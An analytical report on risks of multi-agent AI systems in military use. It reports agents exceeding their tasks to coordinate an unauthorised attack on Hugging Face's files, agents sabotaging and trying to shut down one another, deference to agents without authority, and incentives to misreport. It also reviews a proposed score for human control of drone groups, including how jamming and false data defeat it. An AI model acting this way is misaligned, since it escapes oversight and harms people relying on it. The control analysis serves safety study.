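Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents developed signals for holding and stopping work. A commander would welcome this kind of cooperation from drones that had lost contact with headquarters. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents. The same training could make a military sub-agent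 a good subordinate but also too willing to take orders from an agent with no authority over it.

METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential material. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and METR could not rule out that it had given misleading answers. Redwood Research notes that the agreed scope also left out similar message boards that agents had used during training since May.

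### Copies of one model

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model. Copies can fail together because they respond to a situation in the same way or because they influence one another, and the incident shows signs of both.

The agent that founded the main board did not know that another unauthorised board had appeared about five hours earlier, so two copies with similar problems had reached the same idea separately. Agents relied more on messages when deciding whether to join the attack. Participation on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files.

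Agents that respond to an order in the same way would still do so if the links between them were cut. A military tester could give the same misleading order to ten isolated copies of an agent and then to ten connected copies. If the isolated copies also attacked the wrong road, the radio link would not be the cause.

A copy of the planning agent is also a poor checker because it can make the same errors, just as drones running the same software can all mistake a decoy for a gun. Anderson recommends a monitor from a different model family.

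A team of different models may cooperate less smoothly, however. METR noticed that agents often understood cryptic messages from one another, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models. By contrast, the two models that Hammond and colleagues trained on different driving conventions coordinated poorly. A designer could use copies of one model for the drones that have to coordinate and a different model for the monitor.

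### Which findings transfer to military teams

The delegation problems apply most clearly to military agents, since an orchestrator like Fury's could lose a limit when it delegates a task, as the consultancies' manager agents did. It could also give its sub-agents incompatible tasks. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents working on the same code were given different goals, such as converting it into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down and often escalated to sabotage.

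The concern about shared models also applies to armed forces if they build many agents on one commercial model. But military versions may have extra training or different instructions, which could change how they behave. According to Defense One, OpenAI says the tendency to compromise computer systems "can drop over 100x" under the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. This is the company's own claim, but it is a reason not to apply the rates from a hacking test directly to a fielded system.

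The number of agents also matters. If one agent in 1,000 would start an unauthorised group, a test with 20,000 agents would contain about 20 such agents. If the rate fell a hundredfold, the test would still have an 18% chance of containing at least one, and others might then join its group. At that lower rate, the chance of finding at least one among 20 drones would be 0.02%.

Physical limits also protect a drone group, since a small drone may have half an hour of battery and a jammed radio. In the civilian case, more than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the attack. Planning agents at headquarters don't have these limits and can run for weeks on good networks, so the civilian evidence is a better guide to systems like Agent Network than to the drones over the river. A drone's mistakes are also harder to undo, because nobody can recall a munition that has hit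 the village, whereas a manager can reject a bad loan plan.

Narrower tasks leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong. A drone that can only follow waypoints and report what it detects can't study its scorer. But war produces many impossible tasks, such as an order to destroy a gun the enemy has already moved. An agent that earns credit only for destroying the gun may have an incentive to claim it did. Designers could reduce that incentive by accepting "the gun is not there" as a successful report when other evidence supports it.

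Putting all the agents under one military command would not necessarily prevent them from departing from instructions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use the term "singular governance" for cases where one organisation controls all the agents and can change or stop any of them. OpenAI had that power over its own agents and the attack still happened. A commander would lose much of that power whenever the communications link failed, and would share it with allies in a coalition.

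A clear rule is also not enough to keep agents disciplined, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were acting outside their tasks. Human subordinates can take an objection to a senior officer, but the agents that objected in Shen and colleagues' consultancies could only email colleagues, who ignored them. A military system could send objections straight to the commander and prevent other agents from blocking them. Objections can't get through when the link to the commander is down, so the designer has to decide before the mission whether an unanswered objection stops the task.

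## A proposed score for human control of a drone group

Designers have to decide many things before a mission, including whether a task should stop if the commander goes silent. *The Controllability Trap* (Subramanyam Sahoo, March 2026) proposes basing such decisions on a measure of human control over military AI agents, called the Control Quality Score. The score rises and falls during a mission, and the framework gives the agents less freedom as the score falls.

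### The six measures

The score combines six measures. Each runs from 0, when people have lost control, to 1, when they have full control.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement on what an order means | 1 − average distance between the intended meaning and the agent's reading |
| Effect of a correction | (actual change in behaviour / intended change) / target ratio, at most 1 |
| Agreement on beliefs | 1 − largest gap in confidence / gap limit, at least 0 |
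| Irreversibility budget left | 1 − irreversibility used / budget |
| Freshness of synchronisation | 1 − time since last synchronisation / time limit, at least 0 |
| Coherence of the group | drones that respond and behave correctly / all drones |

To measure agreement on orders, a panel of operators writes orders in everyday language and records exactly what each one means. Testers then measure the distance between the agent's reading and the panel's, both in normal conditions and when a red team supplies misleading context. A distance of 0 means the two readings match, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

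The correction measure shows whether an operator can still change what a drone does. It is the ratio of the change the drone makes to the change the operator ordered. If the operator orders a turn of 40 degrees and the drone turns 10, the ratio is 0.25. Before certifying a system, Sahoo would require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as an order to abort, and 0.6 for moderate ones.

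For beliefs, the framework compares the agent's and the operator's confidence on each important question and takes the largest difference. If a drone assigns a 90% probability to a convoy being military and the operator assigns 30%, the gap on that question is 0.6.

The irreversibility budget limits how much the agents may do that nobody can undo. Each action has a score from 0, such as for reading a database, to 1, such as for transmitting permission to release a weapon. When the total score reaches the budget, the agent has to pause and ask a person for new authority.

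At a synchronisation, the agent summarises its beliefs, plans and commitments, and the operator confirms or corrects them. Control probes help test coherence. They are small, harmless orders, such as to shift a sensor slightly, that a drone cannot distinguish from real ones. A drone counts as coherent if it answered the latest probe correctly and is acting in line with its last confirmed orders.

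### The lowest measure sets the score

The overall score is the minimum of the six measures, because an average could hide a complete failure. If five measures stand at 1 and the correction measure at 0.1, the average is 0.85, although the drones are ignoring almost everything the operator tells them. The minimum is 0.1. Five response levels follow from it:

| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
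| Above 0.8 | Normal operations | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated monitoring | Operators hold more checkpoints and send more probes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted autonomy | Agents may take only reversible actions and must synchronise before starting anything new |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal autonomy | Agents protect themselves and hold position, and need permission for each action |
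| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Agents return to base, hold position or power down |

Software outside the agent enforces these limits, as in runtime assurance, so the agent can't argue its way around them.

Taking the minimum also makes false alarms more likely. If each measure independently had a 2% chance of a falsely low reading, the score would be falsely low 11% of the time. An enemy who wants to lower the score need only attack one measure. The minimum treats the six scales as equivalent, but it may be much more dangerous for half the drones to stop responding than for half the time limit to pass.

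### Eight drones with false sensor data

Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones that receive false sensor data. The score starts at 0.92, falls to 0.64 and then 0.58, and recovers to 0.71 and then 0.86. The group therefore moves from normal operations through elevated monitoring to restricted autonomy, and back. Any score below 0.6 also requires a review after the mission to establish what failed and who was responsible.

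To correct contaminated beliefs, the framework has each agent record which sensors and reports support each belief. In a partial reset, the operator selects the doubtful beliefs, and the system returns the agent's confidence in them to a neutral value. The agent then rebuilds them from sources the operator approves. If the contamination has spread too far to isolate, a full reset returns the agent's whole picture of the situation to a verified starting point.

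Suppose a drone starts with even odds that a convoy is military. A forged camera feed favours "military" by 9 to 1, and a genuine radar reading favours "civilian" by 3 to 1. Together they give odds of 3 to 1 for "military", or a probability of 75%. If the system removes the camera feed and recalculates, the probability drops to 25%.

That works only if the records are complete. If a second drone received the same forged feed and passed on its conclusion as its own report, the false evidence would survive the reset unless the report carried a record of its origin. Sahoo acknowledges that an enemy could also fake signs of contamination to make the drones discard good information. A reset can't undo anything the drones did while they held the false belief. The operator also needs a working link to order a reset.

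The scenario is an invented example, and nobody flew or simulated the drones. Sahoo chose the scores, so the recovery to 0.86 illustrates how the framework is meant to work but is not evidence that it would work in practice. Sahoo also says the measures still need calibrating.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Agreement on orders is the hardest measure to calculate, because no method of computing the distance between two meanings is widely accepted. Work on other kinds of text suggests that automated scoring would be unreliable. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) compared an automated critic with three people who rated 200 software projects written by AI. The critic's scores for similarity of meaning correlated at only 0.37 with the average human rating. The human raters were also inconsistent with one another, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge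 Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the automated metric that best matched human ratings of accuracy correlated with them at 0.63, but this could have been due to chance. Neither study used military orders, which are shorter and may be easier to compare.

Even with a perfect distance measure, the average could hide a critical mistake. An agent that understands nine orders perfectly and completely misreads the tenth scores 0.9, which keeps the group in normal operations even if the tenth order was to abort.

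The correction measure has a similar weakness if it compares only the size of a change. A drone that turns 40 degrees right when ordered to turn 40 degrees left would then score 1.

The belief measure detects disagreement between the drone and the operator, whether or not the operator is right. If a decoy fools both, the gap between their beliefs is zero and the score is perfect. If only the drone recognises the decoy, the score falls. The framework then requires the drone to defer once the operator explicitly overrides it, unless deferring would break a built-in safety rule.

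Coherence is the measure most at odds with mission command. The drone that kept clearing the old bridge would count as coherent because it was acting on its last confirmed orders, while a drone that left its sector to protect the brigade would not. The score measures whether people can direct the group, so a group can score well while doing nothing for the commander's purpose.

### A budget of 25 for eight drones

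In the scenario, each of the eight drones has an irreversibility budget of 5, so together they could use 40. The group's budget is 25. Without the group limit, every drone could stay within its own budget while the group did more permanent damage than the commander had accepted.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated this problem with purchasing agents. Each of 50 agents could place orders of up to $50,000, and their owner was willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert prompted them all to buy at once, every order passed its individual check, but the group reached 2.4 times the owner's limit on average. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, it reached 48 times. A shared budget kept all 300 runs within the limit.

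The agents must also be unable to exceed the budget, since knowing about it may not restrain them. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three language-model agents a shared limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four out of five when it could see the running total. It never exceeded the limit when outside software refused the 21st command. Five runs is a small sample, but the result supports Sahoo's choice to enforce limits from outside.

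Sahoo's formulas make the group's usable budget smaller than the nominal 25 units. After ten fully irreversible actions, the budget measure is 1 − 10/25 = 0.6. An eleventh takes it to 0.56, which puts the group into restricted autonomy and freezes the budget. The group then cannot use the remaining 14 units unless the commander tops up the budget. The framework also sets an alert for a budget measure below 0.3, but the freeze would come first. A designer could fix this by leaving the budget out of the minimum and treating it as a separate limit.

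Setting the score for each action is harder. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither reverse nor compensate for. These categories put actions in a rough order, but they don't determine whether blocking a road for a day should score 0.2 or 0.6.

Adding up the scores can also understate the damage. If the brigade has two bridges, it can still cross after losing one, but losing both ends the operation. The second loss is far worse, although each strike counts as 1. Mohammadi criticises Sahoo's budget on similar grounds, and argues that simple addition suits a few closely supervised agents better than a large group whose losses are linked. In the simulation, when one event both prompted the purchases and made the losses harder to recover, a budget that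 added up separate charges let losses exceed the limit in 59% of runs.

An enemy could also exploit the budget by using decoys to make the drones use it up, leaving none for the real guns. Mohammadi found that when a burst of activity used up an ordinary budget, none was left for later work, and that giving each workflow its own smaller budget protected the others.

### Sharing a budget without a link

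Drones that can't communicate can't keep count of a shared budget. Suppose two drones are out of contact and the group has one unit left. The group could overspend if both are allowed to use it, but the unit is wasted if neither is. Onboard reasoning can't solve this, because each drone's situation looks the same whether or not the other has already acted. Zhu and Wang (2026) prove more generally, in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, that each cut-off agent can safely keep spending only from a share that belongs to it alone.

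The eight drones' individual budgets of 5 are therefore too large. Each drone can check only its own spending, so a silent group could reach 40 and exceed the commander's limit by 60%. Shares of 3 would keep the total to 24. The drawback is the same as with fixed roles in target assignment. If the enemy shoots down four drones before they act, their 12 units are lost, and a survivor that needs a fourth unit can't have it.

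Headquarters must also be careful about reassigning a missing drone's share. Suppose two drones have one unit each. The northern drone fires, but jamming blocks its report. After a while, headquarters assumes the drone has crashed and gives its unit to the southern drone, which fires twice. The group has now taken three irreversible actions on a budget of two. Zhu and Wang propose treating the missing drone's unit as used until there is proof that the action didn't happen and can't happen later. This is safe, but heavy jamming may make much of the budget unavailable.

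### Forty-three minutes of silence

In the scenario, the last synchronisation was at minute 15, and by minute 23 the freshness measure had fallen to 0.85. A loss of 0.15 in eight minutes without synchronisation implies a time limit of 8 / 0.15, or about 53 minutes.

If the link fails just after a synchronisation and nothing else goes wrong, the group leaves normal operations after 11 minutes. It enters restricted autonomy after 21 minutes, minimal autonomy after 32 and its safe state after 43. A jammer could therefore stop all eight drones without deceiving or damaging any of them. After 22 minutes without the link, a healthy group would score 0.58, the same as the deceived group at its worst.

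In practice the group would be useless sooner. Restricted autonomy requires a synchronisation before any new sequence of actions, and minimal autonomy requires permission for each action, but a jammed group can get neither. The framework also limits agents to cautious, reversible actions as soon as they miss a checkpoint, so an enemy who knew the schedule could trigger this limit by jamming for a minute at the right moment.

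A probe could make the score fall faster still. If the operator sends one during jamming and no drone responds, coherence drops to zero, and so does the score on the operator's screen. A score calculated on board would keep falling slowly, because the drones never received the probe. The two scores would then give different levels. Only the on-board score can restrict the drones, because an order from headquarters can't reach them.

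Sahoo anticipates attacks on the score, which he calls "denial-of-governance", and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random. These measures do little against an attacker who can keep jamming. If the threshold for the safe state varied between 0.15 and 0.25, the group would stop after 40 to 45 minutes instead of 43.

A looser time limit would help against jamming, but a group with a mistaken belief would also go uncorrected for longer. With a limit of two hours, the group would reach restricted autonomy after 48 minutes and its safe state after 96. To compare the two dangers, let r be the chance per minute that a sound group develops a serious error that it can't correct without contact. Let g be the gain from a minute of sound operation and h the harm from a minute with the error. After t minutes of silence, the group is still sound with probability e^(−rt), and continuing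 is worthwhile only while

t < ln(1 + g/h) / r

If r is 1% a minute and an error does as much harm as sound operation does good, the group should continue for 69 minutes. If an error does ten times as much harm, the group should stop after less than ten minutes. Stopping at 43 minutes would be right if an error did about twice as much harm as sound operation did good. A camera drone and an armed drone should therefore have different limits, as should the camera and weapon on an armed drone.

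The formula assumes that stopping does no harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from safety engineering that treats a control action as a possible hazard. It can be unsafe to take the action when it isn't needed, to leave it out when it is, to take it at the wrong time, or to keep it up for the wrong length of time. A move to the safe state can go wrong in all these ways. For example, if the drones are watching for an ambush while the brigade crosses, sending them home at minute 43 leaves the brigade without warning.

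### Authority granted in advance

A commander who expects jamming could decide before launch what the drones may do without contact. At the river, each armed drone might have a share of 3 units and 30 minutes after losing its link to attack three named gun positions. After that, it could keep observing but not fire. Unlike the score, this permit would let the drones finish an approved task through a short period of jamming. The commander would also know in advance that the drones could take at most 24 units of irreversible action, within a known area and time.

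The permit's expiry has to allow for actions already under way. Zhu and Wang note that the expiry of time-limited authority doesn't undo what an agent has already started. If a munition takes four minutes to reach its target and nothing may land after minute 30, the last release has to come by minute 26. The drones should also time the permit with their own clocks, since an enemy who forges satellite signals might be able to change the time the drones receive.

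Proposals from outside Sahoo's framework also call for limits on autonomy. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends a time condition that would allow fully autonomous attacks only as an exception for particular missions. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point calls for an enforcement layer that controls what autonomous systems may do while they operate. Officials could test this layer on a range and examine it after a mission. Neither publication shows that such a layer would work under jamming. Mohammadi's simulation doesn't either, because it never split the network.

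The commander also can't cancel a permit while the drones are out of contact. If the engineers move the crossing or villagers take shelter beside one of the guns, the drones keep their authority until the commander regains contact and cancels it, or the time runs out. Jamming would then keep an outdated order in force, whereas under Sahoo's score it would stop the group.

The hardest case is an enemy who uses both attacks, feeding the drones false data and then jamming the link before anyone can correct it. A designer could make the permit depend on the score at last contact. A group cut off at 0.92 would keep its full 30 minutes, while one cut off at 0.58 could only observe. That would help if the operator had noticed the disagreement before the link was jammed. If the false data had fooled the operator as well, the belief measure would still be 1, and the drones would set off to attack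 the wrong targets with a full permit.
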